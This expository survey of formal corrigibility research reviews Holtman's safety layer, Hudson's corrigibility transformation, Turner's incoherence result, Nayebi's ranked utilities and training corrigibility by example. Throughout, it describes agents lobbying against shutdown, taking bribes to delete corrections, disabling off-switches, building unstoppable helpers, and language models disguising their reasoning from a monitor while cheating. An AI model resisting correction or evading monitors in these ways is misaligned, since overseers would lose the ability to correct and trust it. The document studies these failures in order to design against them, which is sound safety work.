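The running example is an agent in charge of a car factory. At each step it can build ten petrol cars, worth 2 points each, or ten electric cars, worth 1 point each. After six steps, people decide that petrol cars do too much harm and press a button, which makes each new petrol car worth −2 points from then on. The agent can also give up one petrol car, and its 2 points, to lobby for a later press. Each step of delay is worth 10 points, so if one round of lobbying delays the press by 0.6 of a step, it gains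 about 6 points before discounting.

In Holtman's simulations, the agent obeyed the button but lobbied people not to press it. When each round of lobbying gained 1.5 steps or more, they never pressed it during the factory's 25-step life.

The safety layer pays the agent a single correction when somebody presses the button:

correction = V_N − V_S

V_N is the discounted reward that an agent with the original goal could earn from that state of the factory, and V_S is what an agent with only the post-press goal could earn. With 19 steps left and a discount factor of 0.9, V_N is 173.0 and V_S is 86.5, so the correction is 86.5. The agent earns another 86.5 from electric cars, which brings its total to 173.0, so it loses nothing from the press. With the layer in place, the agent didn't lobby at any lobbying strength Holtman tried.

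Holtman's correction depends on the actual state when the button is pressed, unlike the one Soares and colleagues used. In their coin example, an agent with Holtman's correction gains nothing by building an arm to press the button on tails, because V_N is 0 once the coin has landed tails.

The layer also gives the agent a reason to protect its own shutdown rule. Suppose the agent could edit the rule so that petrol cars still earned 2 points after the press. It judges this plan by its current reward function, under which 19 steps of petrol cars after the press are worth −173.0. The correction stays at 86.5, because V_S is what an agent following the unedited rule would have earned. Editing the rule would therefore lower the total from 173.0 to −86.5, so the agent leaves it alone. The older correction would have grown to cancel this loss.

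Holtman proves that the agent behaves exactly like one with the original goal before the press and exactly like one with the post-press goal afterwards. The proof requires three conditions:

- One of the agent's best actions always leaves its reward function intact.
- The reward for an outcome doesn't depend on which reward function the agent contains.
- The rest of the world also behaves in the same way whichever of these functions the agent contains.

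Holtman found that the proof needs the last condition and that the agent could gain by breaking it. The agent could build a device that stops electric car production if it detects an agent with only the post-press goal. The real agent has the combined reward function, so it never sets off the device. But V_S is calculated for an agent that would set it off, so V_S falls to 0, the correction rises to 173.0 and the agent's total rises to 259.5. Harms's formula had a similar flaw, because the AI could lower a subtracted term by treating an imaginary case differently from the real one. Holtman's paper includes a more complex version of the layer that doesn't need the last condition.

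The layer gives less protection against what the agent builds. V_S starts from the factory's actual state, so if the agent has added a second assembly line that nobody can stop, V_S is lower and the correction offsets the loss. If a stoppable line and an unstoppable one cost the same, the agent is indifferent between them. Holtman therefore adds a penalty of 10,000 points whenever V_S is below 5, and the agent then builds the stoppable line.

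The penalty doesn't cover a production line that makes only petrol engines, because the post-press goal counts whole cars. Holtman still expects capable agents to seek control over their helpers, since the agents' plans may change, and suggests that society keep components with stop functions cheaper than those without. These hopes are reasonable, but the proof doesn't cover them. Even if agents do seek this control, people may not be able to stop the helpers.

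### Bribes and leftover lobbying

The guarantee fails in what Holtman calls hostile universes. In one simulated world, an unstoppable weasel chews through the agent's wiring and scrambles its reward function, which no design could survive. In another, a cat offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes the correction. The agent refuses an offer of four cars but accepts six and then starts lobbying.

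An extra penalty of 10,000 points for any change to the reward function raised the number of cars needed to outweigh such a change to about 5,000. But a large penalty might also lead the agent to devote many resources to protecting itself from giant meteorites, and anybody could extort two cars from it with a barely credible threat to edit its goal.

Even in a friendly world, the layer removes only the agent's reason to care about the button itself. In another simulation, the agent could press or disable the button as a side effect of building cars. It was willing to do either if this raised production by 1%, but did neither if it lowered production by 1%. Designers therefore have to make tampering difficult enough to reduce production. Holtman suggests having the agent keep its original goal only while it receives signed messages from a control center, so that disabling the button would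 require breaking the encryption or stealing the key.

It is harder to penalize an agent for influencing people. For example, an agent might run an advertising campaign to sell more petrol cars, and the campaign might also delay the vote to ban them. Holtman acknowledges that an agent can satisfy every requirement in the paper and still do some "lobbying for other reasons".

Indifference also makes the agent plan badly for corrections it can foresee. In one run, it stopped production on the sixth step to double the capacity of its petrol line. The button press came immediately afterwards, so it never used the new capacity.

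### Hudson's transformation

Hudson's corrigibility transformation, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, doesn't compensate the agent for being corrected. Instead, it rewards the agent for choosing actions that would be good if it could refuse correction. The transformation has four steps:

1. Let the agent refuse, at no cost, any update that arrives through a designated channel.
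2. For each action, predict the total reward under the original goal if the agent took that action, refused any update, and went on pursuing the original goal.
3. Pay the agent this prediction when it chooses the action, before it carries the action out, and count no later rewards.
4. Add a fixed bonus if the agent chose to accept updates.

For example, suppose an agent gets 32 points for reaching a target, and each step multiplies the value by 0.95. The direct route takes six steps but crosses a tile that sends a shutdown signal 90% of the time. A detour of four more steps takes the agent past a button that disables the tile. These rewards and probabilities come from one of Hudson's experiments, but the lengths of the routes are made up. With a bonus of 8, the values are:

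| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse shutdown | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| Direct route, accept shutdown | 2.4 | 31.5 |
| Press the button first, refuse shutdown | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| Press the button first, accept shutdown | 19.2 | 27.2 |

With the original goal, the agent takes the direct route and refuses to shut down. If the designers forbid refusal, it presses the button first, since 19.2 is more than 2.4. With the transformed goal, it takes the direct route and accepts shutdown. It also has no reason to provoke a shutdown, because it gets the bonus for being willing to accept one, whether or not a signal comes.

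The prediction has to be based on the agent continuing to refuse later. If it were based on the agent accepting a signal when it reached the tile, the first step of the direct route would be worth only 2.4, and the agent would go and press the button.

Hudson proves several results about this goal. They apply to any original goal that doesn't value its own survival for its own sake, and most of them assume that the world responds to what the agent does and not to which goal it has:

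- **Performance.** Until the first update request, the agent earns as much under the original goal as an agent that had that goal. No other corrigible goal would do better if updates had no effect.
- **Overrides.** The agent has no reason to avoid being stopped partway through an action. Its reward is already settled, so an interruption can't reduce it. When the agent has a rich enough choice of actions, only goals that ignore the results of actions in this way have this property.
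- **Self-modification.** The agent gains nothing by tampering with its goal or with the system that scores it, because any change comes too late to affect the current reward and later rewards don't count. This holds even if training has left the agent caring about the score itself.

### Gridworlds and language models

Hudson tested the transformation in a small grid with two shutdown tiles on the way to the target. One was a designated channel and the other was not, and each had a button that disabled it. Hudson trained each kind of agent 64 times. With both tiles active, the agents responded to the designated channel as follows:

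| Training | Accepted shutdown | Pressed the button to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 6% | 11% |
| Extra reward of 2 for shutting down | 6% | 11% |
| Extra reward of 128 for shutting down | 9% | 11% |
| Not allowed to refuse | 0% | 63% |
| Transformed goal | 89% | 3% |

Since the signal came only 90% of the time, 89% is close to perfect. When neither tile was active, the transformed agent always reached the target.

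In a second grid, agents earned points for picking fruit. Picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that would make them pick only ripe fruit. Where fruit was scarce, the transformed agent accepted 95% of updates, compared with 74% for an agent with a large reward for accepting them and 5% for an ordinary one. Agents that couldn't refuse updates learned to avoid picking unripe fruit under supervision. Where fruit was plentiful, they picked roughly 17 times as many unripe fruits unsupervised as supervised.

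The experiment with language models on coding tasks is weaker evidence. The transformed goal included an explicit instruction to act as though they would disable their monitor "without actually disabling" it, so the steep drop in disabling mainly shows that the models followed that instruction.

The models' reasoning is more informative. When it could disable the monitor, Kimi-K2.5 tried to disguise its reasoning in 47% of the cases where it cheated. With the transformed goal, this fell to 0.2%, even though the model was still told that disguise could help. But the new instruction also left out the request not to get caught, which may explain part of the drop. The other two models rarely disguised their reasoning in either condition.

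Nobody trained these models on transformed rewards, though Hudson expects such training to work more robustly than a prompt. *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, a less formal presentation of the idea, argues that these rewards would consistently reinforce corrigible behavior even in models that don't really pursue goals. This is plausible, but training would depend on accurate predictions of what happens when the agent refuses, and a well-trained agent would rarely refuse. Hudson suggests randomly overriding some of the agent's choices to accept, so that it keeps seeing what refusal leads to.

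### Channels that nobody designated

The transformation protects only the channels that designers have listed. In the first grid, the agent was meant to disable the undesignated tile, since an agent shouldn't let just anyone change its goal. But the same rule applies to well-meaning people. If the designated channel is a signed message and an engineer tries to unplug the agent instead, the agent has as much reason to stop the engineer as it had under its original goal. An agent with a bad enough goal might seize control of the building to prevent such interference, while still accepting every signed message that reached it.

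The agent must also lose something by tampering with a designated channel, as in Holtman's design. If cutting the signal cable let the agent reach the target in five steps instead of six, the prediction would rise from 23.5 to 24.8, and the agent would cut the cable. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may block a shutdown as an unintended side effect, and that it may do a lot of damage before anybody asks it to stop. Hudson suggests combining the transformation with methods that make agents cautious, such as attainable utility preservation.

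Harms awarded Hudson $14,000 from his research fund that September. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (2026), Harms called the transformation "perhaps the most clear advance" of the past year, but didn't consider any of the year's publications a huge leap in understanding corrigibility.

### Keeping the property, or having no reason to destroy it

Hudson's theorem on self-modification gives a weaker guarantee than it may appear to, because an agent with no reason to change its goal may also have no reason to keep it. Under the paper's definitions, the transformed agent predicts its reward as though it will pursue the original goal from now on. It would therefore predict the same reward for an action that turned it back into an agent with the original goal as for one that left it unchanged. If changing back saved a step on the way to the target, the agent would change back and then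 start refusing updates. It would avoid adopting an unrelated goal, because that would lower the predicted reward.

The basic version has a worse problem with helpers, because it values unstoppable ones more than stoppable ones. Suppose a helper is worth 10 points if it keeps running, and a stoppable helper has a 90% chance of being stopped. The prediction assumes that the agent refuses updates to itself, but not that it refuses updates to the helper, so a stoppable helper has an expected value of 1 point and an unstoppable one 10.

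Hudson's extension deals with this by letting the agent refuse updates for its helpers and successors too. Both kinds of helper are then worth 10 points in the prediction. The extension also subtracts a penalty, larger than any possible gain, for creating an agent that isn't corrigible or that would create others that aren't. Hudson proves that this passes corrigibility on without reducing performance, apart from the effect of the penalty. But the proof assumes a known list of the actions that create such agents. Hudson suggests starting with actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal, which would miss a helper that the agent wrote as ordinary code or hired.

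The designs compare as follows:

| Design | Changing its own goal | Building an unstoppable helper |
|---|---|---|
| Harms's formula, with most weight on the present | Depends on what the principal's order reveals | Depends on what the order reveals |
| Holtman's layer | Resists, unless the bribe is large enough | Indifferent |
| Holtman's layer with the penalty | Resists, unless the bribe is large enough | Avoids it if the post-press goal counts the harm |
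| Hudson's transformation | Avoids unrelated goals, but is indifferent to changing back | Prefers it to a stoppable one |
| Hudson's extension | Avoids any change on the list | Avoids any helper on the list |

Only Holtman's agent has a reason of its own to defend the rule that makes it correctable. That is valuable if the rule is right, but the agent will defend a faulty rule too. If programmers tried to fix a mistake in the rule by any route except the button, the agent would have a reason to stop them. Holtman therefore recommends that once the button is pressed, the agent's goal should be to quickly accept authorized changes to its original goal, but leaves the design of such a goal as an open problem. Hudson's agent would let programmers replace its whole goal, including any mistakes in the transformation, as long as they used a designated channel.

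## Quantity to maximize, constraint or disposition

Holtman's agent would defend a faulty safety rule as firmly as a sound one, and every formal definition of corrigibility so far has had faults. How much harm a fault does depends partly on how the AI uses the definition. Designers could have the AI maximize a measure of its principal's power. They could instead give the AI some other goal and treat corrigibility as a constraint, which rules out certain plans however well they serve that goal. Or they could write no formula and train the AI on examples until accepting correction becomes a disposition, a settled tendency in its behavior. One way to compare these approaches is to suppose that the definition is slightly wrong and the AI is very good at finding plans that score well.

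### One goal, with nothing to trade it against

The case for maximizing corrigibility starts with how other goals can conflict with it. Suppose an AI values both corrigibility and running a profitable company. Staying switched on, gathering money and keeping its goals unchanged all help with profit, so it will often be able to gain a lot of profit by giving up a little corrigibility. Harms argues that this pressure could eliminate corrigibility in any design that balances it against something else.

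If corrigibility is the only goal, Potham and Harms expect the same pressures to work in the principal's favor. The AI would look after itself only because the principal needs a working tool, so an order to shut down would remove its reason to keep running. It would have no reason to protect its goal from the principal's changes, because the goal is to let the principal make them. If told to maximize a company's profits, it would ask about the timeframe and the acceptable methods, and make sure the principal could change or cancel the objective at any time. Harms adds that corrigibility is much simpler than human values, so developers have less to get exactly right. He also thinks people might recover if developers narrowly missed corrigibility, while narrowly missing human values could be a catastrophe.

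Potham and Harms's argument for a single goal supports training a disposition as much as maximizing a quantity. Reinforcement learning on a formal measure is only one of the five training methods they list, and another is fine-tuning on examples of corrigible behavior.

Giving an AI a formula as its only goal is dangerous because no other goal restrains it where the formula is wrong. An AI that also cared about people's welfare might hesitate to ruin the world for a higher score on Harms's discarded formula, but one that cared only about the score would not hesitate.

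### Softening the maximum

Soft maximization is Heitzig and Potham's attempt to limit this danger. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, the probability of taking action *a* in state *s* is proportional to

2^(β × Q(*s*, *a*)), where Q(*s*, *a*) = −log₂ E[2^(−L(next state))]

L is their long-term aggregate of human power, so Q is the action's score in bits. The parameter β (beta) sets how strongly the AI maximizes. When β is 0, the AI chooses at random, and as β grows, it chooses the best action more reliably. Heitzig and Potham used a similar rule in their 2025 experiment, with β at 5. At that setting, each extra bit multiplies the odds of an action by 2⁵ = 32. If the AI is choosing between two actions one bit apart, it takes the better one 97% of the time. If they are a tenth of a bit apart, that falls to 59%.

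A finite β is meant to guard against actions that only seem empowering, either because the AI's model of the world is wrong or because the measure leaves out some important aspect of power. It helps when the errors are small, since the AI doesn't always choose one action over another for a tenth of a bit that may be noise. It helps very little when the errors are large. If a flaw overrates an action by 10 bits, the odds in its favor are 2⁵⁰ to 1, or about 10¹⁵ to 1. A more capable AI searches through more plans, so it is more likely to find one that the measure badly overrates.

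Lowering β to 0.1 would reduce those odds to 2 to 1. But almost half the time, the AI would then also take an action that actually reduces people's power by one bit.

Softness has its own risks when a bad choice is irreversible. At β = 5, an AI with a 3% chance of taking the worse of two actions has about a 95% chance of taking it at least once in 100 opportunities. The rule also depends on how the model divides up actions. If there is one good action and 1,000 variations of a bad one, each scoring one bit less, the AI takes one of the bad ones 97% of the time, even though it correctly ranks them all below the good action.

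### What a reward for outcomes can't express

Turner showed that agents that maximize a reward for outcomes face a more basic difficulty, because one natural way of demanding corrigibility requires VNM-incoherent preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as though maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Preferences that break those conditions are VNM-incoherent.

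His example has three states, A, B and C. The agent starts in B, acts for ten steps, and gets a reward that depends only on its final state. On the first step it can take an action called "disable", after which nobody can correct it and it moves freely. Otherwise people give it a new policy that takes it to A, and its own choices no longer matter.

If A is worth 5, B is worth 8 and C is worth 3, the agent disables the correction and stays in B, because 8 is more than 5.

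Turner calls an agent weakly corrigible to a new policy if at least one of its best plans allows the correction, and strictly corrigible if all of them do. This agent is weakly corrigible only if A is worth at least as much as B and C, which is true for two of the six ways of assigning the rewards 8, 5 and 3. With *n* states, the share is 1 in *n*. The agent can never be strictly corrigible, because even when ending up in A is best, it can do equally well by disabling the correction and going to A itself.

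People want to be able to redirect an agent anywhere, not just to A. An agent is weakly corrigible to all three destinations only if A, B and C are worth the same to it, and then it has no reason to do anything in particular. If the agent is strictly corrigible only because it already prefers the place people want to send it, the power to correct it adds very little.

The designers could let the reward depend on whether people have corrected the agent. If every state is worth 10 after a correction and at most 8 without one, the agent is strictly corrigible to all three destinations. But if people would leave the agent alone unless it tricked them into correcting it, the same rewards give it a reason to trick them. Removing that reason requires that a correction never make an outcome more valuable, yet the agent strictly prefers a freely offered correction only if the correction does make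 an outcome more valuable. The incoherence is that no single ranking of final outcomes can meet both requirements.

The result covers every reward function that scores only the final state, whether or not that state includes a record of the correction. Turner thinks it also covers rewards for the final state and action together. He left open whether it covers rewards summed over all ten steps. Such rewards could penalize "disable" at any step, but he regarded that as a patch. He also assumed that people's choice of correction doesn't depend on what the agent does. If it does, the agent has less reason to resist correction and more reason to steer people toward the corrections it prefers.

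The result does not apply to goals defined over whole histories. A designer could give 10 points to every history in which the agent neither disables the correction nor tricks anyone, and zero to the rest. These preferences are coherent and give the right answer in both worlds. But the designer must still define "tricks", so the difficulty shifts to defining manipulation.

Utility indifference avoids this problem in another way. It would add a bonus of 8 − 5 = 3 if the correction leads to A and 8 − 3 = 5 if it leads to C, so the agent always expects 8. The agent is then weakly corrigible to every destination, and strictly corrigible if disabling the correction lowers its utility even slightly. The bonus depends on what the agent could have reached in that world, so it isn't a fixed reward for outcomes. Attainable utility preservation also adapts to the world, because it penalizes departures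 from whatever would happen if the agent did nothing. If people would send an idle agent to C, the penalty discourages the agent from avoiding C. Turner found that this works only in a fairly narrow range of situations.

The theorem doesn't cover measures of a principal's power either. These measures depend on what the principal could have brought about by choosing differently, which the final state alone doesn't determine. The theorem is therefore a good argument against adding corrigibility to an ordinary reward as a bonus for certain outcomes, but it doesn't show that maximizing human power is incoherent.

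### Nayebi's ranked utilities

One advantage of a constraint is that an AI only has to meet it. If the principal must keep a working off-switch, the AI gains nothing by adding more of them, so it can do other useful work. Nayebi builds constraints of this kind from five utilities, ranked so that a lower one can't outweigh a higher one.

In the simplest version, an assistant sends the human a message and then chooses among three moves. It can wait for approval, act at once, which disables the off-switch, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it act or switches it off. The utilities are:

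| Utility | Score |
|---|---|
| U₁, deference | 1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off |
| U₂, switch access | Minus any change in the predicted chance that the off-switch works |
| U₃, truthfulness | 1 if every statement in the message is true, otherwise −1 |
| U₄, low impact | Minus the average change in a set of auxiliary goals, compared with doing nothing |
| U₅, the task | Between −B and B |

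The assistant maximizes α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅. The weights decrease from α₁ to α₅, and they must also satisfy three conditions, which Nayebi calls weight gaps:

- α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₄ > 2Bα₅/*c*

Here *c* is the size of the smallest impact penalty above zero. If B is 1 and *c* is 0.1, the weights 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 are sufficient. An assistant that acts at once then scores at most −34 + 22 + 1 = −11. One that waits for approval scores at least 34 − 22 − 21 − 1 = −10, even if it lies, has the largest possible impact and fails completely at its task. Acting without approval therefore always scores lower, however well the assistant does the task.

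Theorem 1 states that, whatever the human and the assistant each know, every best policy in this game waits, leaves the switch usable, tells the truth, minimizes its impact, and only then pursues the task. In other versions of the off-switch game, giving the human more information can make an assistant less willing to wait.

The theorem assumes that the five utilities are correct and that a truthful message with no impact is always available. Part of the result is also built into the setup. U₁ directly rewards the assistant for waiting, and the rules of the game switch the assistant off whenever the human orders it, so it cannot wait and then ignore the answer.

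Nayebi uses two small cases to prove that corrigibility and net benefit are independent. In the first, acting is always worth −2, switching off is worth −1, and the human approves everything. A fully corrigible assistant waits, tells the truth, receives approval and produces −2. In the second, acting is worth slightly more than 0 and switching off is worth 0. An assistant that disables the switch, says nothing and acts produces a small benefit while violating the requirements. Nayebi adds Carey and Everitt's conditions of vigilance and caution to guarantee a result of at least 0 in the single-round game.

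### Many rounds and learned utilities

Theorem 3 covers many rounds and allows for errors in the learned utilities and in the assistant's planning. It bounds the probability that the assistant ever acts without approval, lies or has an avoidable impact. With no errors, that probability is zero. The theorem also covers subagents, but only because it defines creating one as passing on the same five utilities. Nayebi also proves that no program can always determine whether an arbitrary agent modified by an attacker will ever misbehave, though checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

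With errors, the guarantee is much weaker than the word "bounded" suggests. The margins protecting the safety utilities must exceed anything the assistant could gain or lose in later rounds, which the proof takes to be up to 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, where γ is the discount factor. Nayebi calculates that, even in the best case, larger weights can achieve this only if γ is below 1/3, and that designers must otherwise clip the rewards.

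The ranking makes the limit stricter. The four safety weights add up to more than 4.5 times α₄, while the margin that protects low impact is smaller than α₄, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/10. An assistant with so low a γ would value a reward in the next round at less than a tenth of the same reward now. It would hardly plan ahead, whereas shutdown is a problem mainly for agents that plan ahead.

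The bound on failure also grows by a factor of 1/γ with each round. If γ is 0.1, ten rounds multiply the effect of any error by about 1.1 billion. A separate bound applies to a meter that tracks lost human control from 0 to 1. Even if the assistant breaks none of the safety rules, this bound allows a 96% chance that the meter will pass 0.9 over ten rounds.

The guarantee of net benefit over many rounds is effectively empty. It requires the worst expected task result under safe behavior to be at least B, the best possible result. This can hold only if the two are equal, and then the formula permits no error.

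### When a limit is in the wrong place

The theorem requires the learned utilities to be nearly right in every possible history, although the paper's abstract refers to mean-squared error. The difference matters when the optimizer is strong. Suppose the learned truthfulness score is perfect except in one history in a million, where it gives a lie 1 instead of −1. The mean-squared error is only 0.000004, but the error in that one history is the largest possible. A weak optimizer may never come across that history, but a strong one has a reason to look for it if a lie would help with its task.

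A fault in a formula is still usually less dangerous when the formula is a constraint than when it is a quantity to maximize. In the ten-goal example, Harms's formula gave obedience 90 points and ruining the world 180. Suppose the formula were instead a constraint that required a score of at least 90. An AI managing a warehouse would satisfy it by obeying and would gain nothing from a higher score. But the constraint wouldn't forbid ruining the world, so the AI would still do that if it somehow helped the warehouse.

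Designers also have to decide where each limit goes. In Nayebi's design, they choose the auxiliary goals, how many steps ahead to check the off-switch, and how small an impact counts. If the smallest penalty were 0.001, α₄ would have to be more than 2,000 times α₅. In a February 2026 revision, Nayebi suggests rounding impacts up to the next step on a coarse scale, or ignoring those below a threshold. Rounding up penalizes slight side effects heavily, while a threshold lets an AI split a large change into many small ones to avoid the penalty. With a threshold of 0.01, for example, a hundred actions with an impact of 0.009 each could add up to 0.9 without any penalty.

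The revised version also changes what "doing nothing" means. The 2025 design compared the assistant's action with a world in which nothing changed, while the new one compares it with how the world would have developed without the assistant. Suppose a storm is about to cut the power to the off-switch. Under the old definition, the assistant has a reason to protect the switch because it loses points if the switch fails. Under the new one, it loses points for saving the switch, since the switch would have failed without its help. The revision stops penalizing the assistant for changes it didn't cause, but it penalizes the kind of repair that Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible system to make.

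Another addition penalizes the assistant for any change to its own utilities and weights, including changes it gets people to make. This discourages tampering, but it also discourages the assistant from reporting mistakes in its weights, because if people corrected a mistake it reported, the report would have caused the change.

Nayebi responds to the worry about true but misleading statements by arguing that the low-impact utility should block those that lead to irreversible outcomes. Whether it does depends on the auxiliary goals. An assistant that used accurate records to steer a patient toward the weaker treatment would be penalized only if one of those goals was sensitive to the patient's recovery. In the revised paper, Nayebi also acknowledges that the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models, and presents them as a guide to what developers should learn to estimate.

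A measure of power can also serve as a constraint. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* mentions requiring that L never fall, or never fall below its starting value, but warns that this may be impossible to satisfy. If a flood is coming and people will have less power than before whatever the AI does, the constraint forbids every available action. The designers then need another rule for what the AI should do, and that rule could be wrong too.

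### Teaching by example

Harms prefers carefully chosen examples to an approximated formula. He would begin with a small set of familiar tasks, work out as exhaustively as possible what manipulation would look like in them, and train the AI to be passive everywhere else. Developers would then gradually relax this passivity.

Potham and Harms have drafted examples that use a made-up synonym, "anapartistic", because language models associate the word "corrigibility" with ethical reasoning and with balancing many people's interests. In one example, the principal tells the agent to throw away all the food in the pantry, and the agent gives the unexpired cans to a food bank. Potham and Harms mark this as a failure because the agent was pursuing something other than the principal's power to correct it. In another, which they mark as a success, the agent borrows a dictionary to learn the principal's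 language and puts it back where it found it, in case moving it has unexpected consequences.

A reader of the pantry example sees at once that the agent did something it wasn't told to do. A formula for power could easily miss this, because the principal's later options are much the same whether the cans go to a landfill or a food bank.

Potham and Harms propose training models of 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters in this way, to test whether corrigibility persists as models get larger. They would also have the principal tell a model how to treat other people and later give it conflicting instructions, to see whether it follows the new ones. Their paper is a research plan and reports no results.

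Small mistakes may do less damage in a trained disposition than in a formula. One wrong verdict among thousands of examples might shift an AI's behavior slightly, whereas one misplaced minus sign made Harms's formula reward ruin. An AI with a trained disposition also doesn't necessarily search for whatever scores highest under the definition. In a warning he later added to his analysis of the three states, Turner wrote that reward mostly reinforces patterns of behavior and that it is a mistake to treat it as specifying the AI's goal.

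But training is a powerful optimizer too. If graders reliably overlook a certain kind of flattery, training will produce more of it. The examples may also fit several concepts of manipulation, and a reader of Harms's essay pointed out that luck would then determine which one the AI learned. Harms agreed that developers would have to start with a hodgepodge of conservative examples. He expected early versions to generalize wrongly in many ways, but hoped they would err on the side of caution.

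Developers already use written documents to shape a model's dispositions. Carlsmith (2026), who helped write the constitution that Anthropic uses for Claude, describes it in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, speaking only for himself. A constitution describes the values and behavior that a company intends its AI to have, and OpenAI calls its own version a model spec. The model can read such a document as instructions, but Carlsmith considers it more important for creating and grading training data. He thinks it may be better to see the document as a guide to raising the model than as a law for the model to follow. If so, a sentence about accepting correction works differently from one of Nayebi's constraints, because it affects behavior only through the examples and grades that people or other models derive from it. Publishing the document lets outsiders tell whether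 a model that resists correction is doing what its developer intended. Claude's constitution covers only Anthropic's mainline production models, but Carlsmith thinks that such documents should ideally also cover models that a company uses internally or for research.

### The attractor basin

Small mistakes would matter even less if a nearly corrigible AI helped correct them. Paul Christiano described the target as a broad basin, meaning that an AI that starts near it would tend to move closer. Potham and Harms call this the attractor hypothesis. An AI that mostly wants its principal to be able to correct it has a reason to become easier to correct, so it might point out its own flaws and help repair them. For example, if part of the AI began planning to deceive its principal, another part might notice, leave a note for the developers and shut the whole system down.

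Harms has since come to think that the basin picture hides a serious difficulty. It places minds close together if they are similarly corrigible, but developers change a mind by adjusting its parameters or design. A small adjustment could greatly change how corrigible the AI is, and a small improvement in corrigibility could require a very large adjustment. He imagines a case in which neural networks can come close to perfect corrigibility but never reach it. Such an AI would seem to be well inside the basin, yet improving it further would require an almost entirely new kind of mind, and its developers couldn't count on that mind being as corrigible as the old one. The AI's willingness to help would still be useful, but it wouldn't reduce the size of the change required.

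His other doubt concerns feedback. When an engine makes a grinding noise, a mechanic can replace parts until the noise stops. That doesn't prove the fault is gone, but driving the car will usually show whether it is. Developers can't safely test a very powerful AI this way, because the first serious failure might be irreversible.

Developers have to rely on tests, which become less informative as developers repair the flaws they reveal. Suppose an AI has 20 flaws and the tests can detect 15 of them. After those 15 are repaired, the AI passes every test, and the developers cannot tell it from an AI with no flaws. A stronger optimizer makes this worse, because training against the tests may also teach the AI to hide flaws that they would otherwise have detected.

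Harms thinks theory is the main way to avoid this problem. A person who understands engines knows to check the exhaust for the wrong mixture of air and fuel, even when the engine sounds fine. With a good theory of minds, developers could similarly know what to examine after the obvious signs of trouble have disappeared, and what strains an AI will face once it is in use. He expects developers without such a theory to produce systems that look safer and safer but aren't safe.
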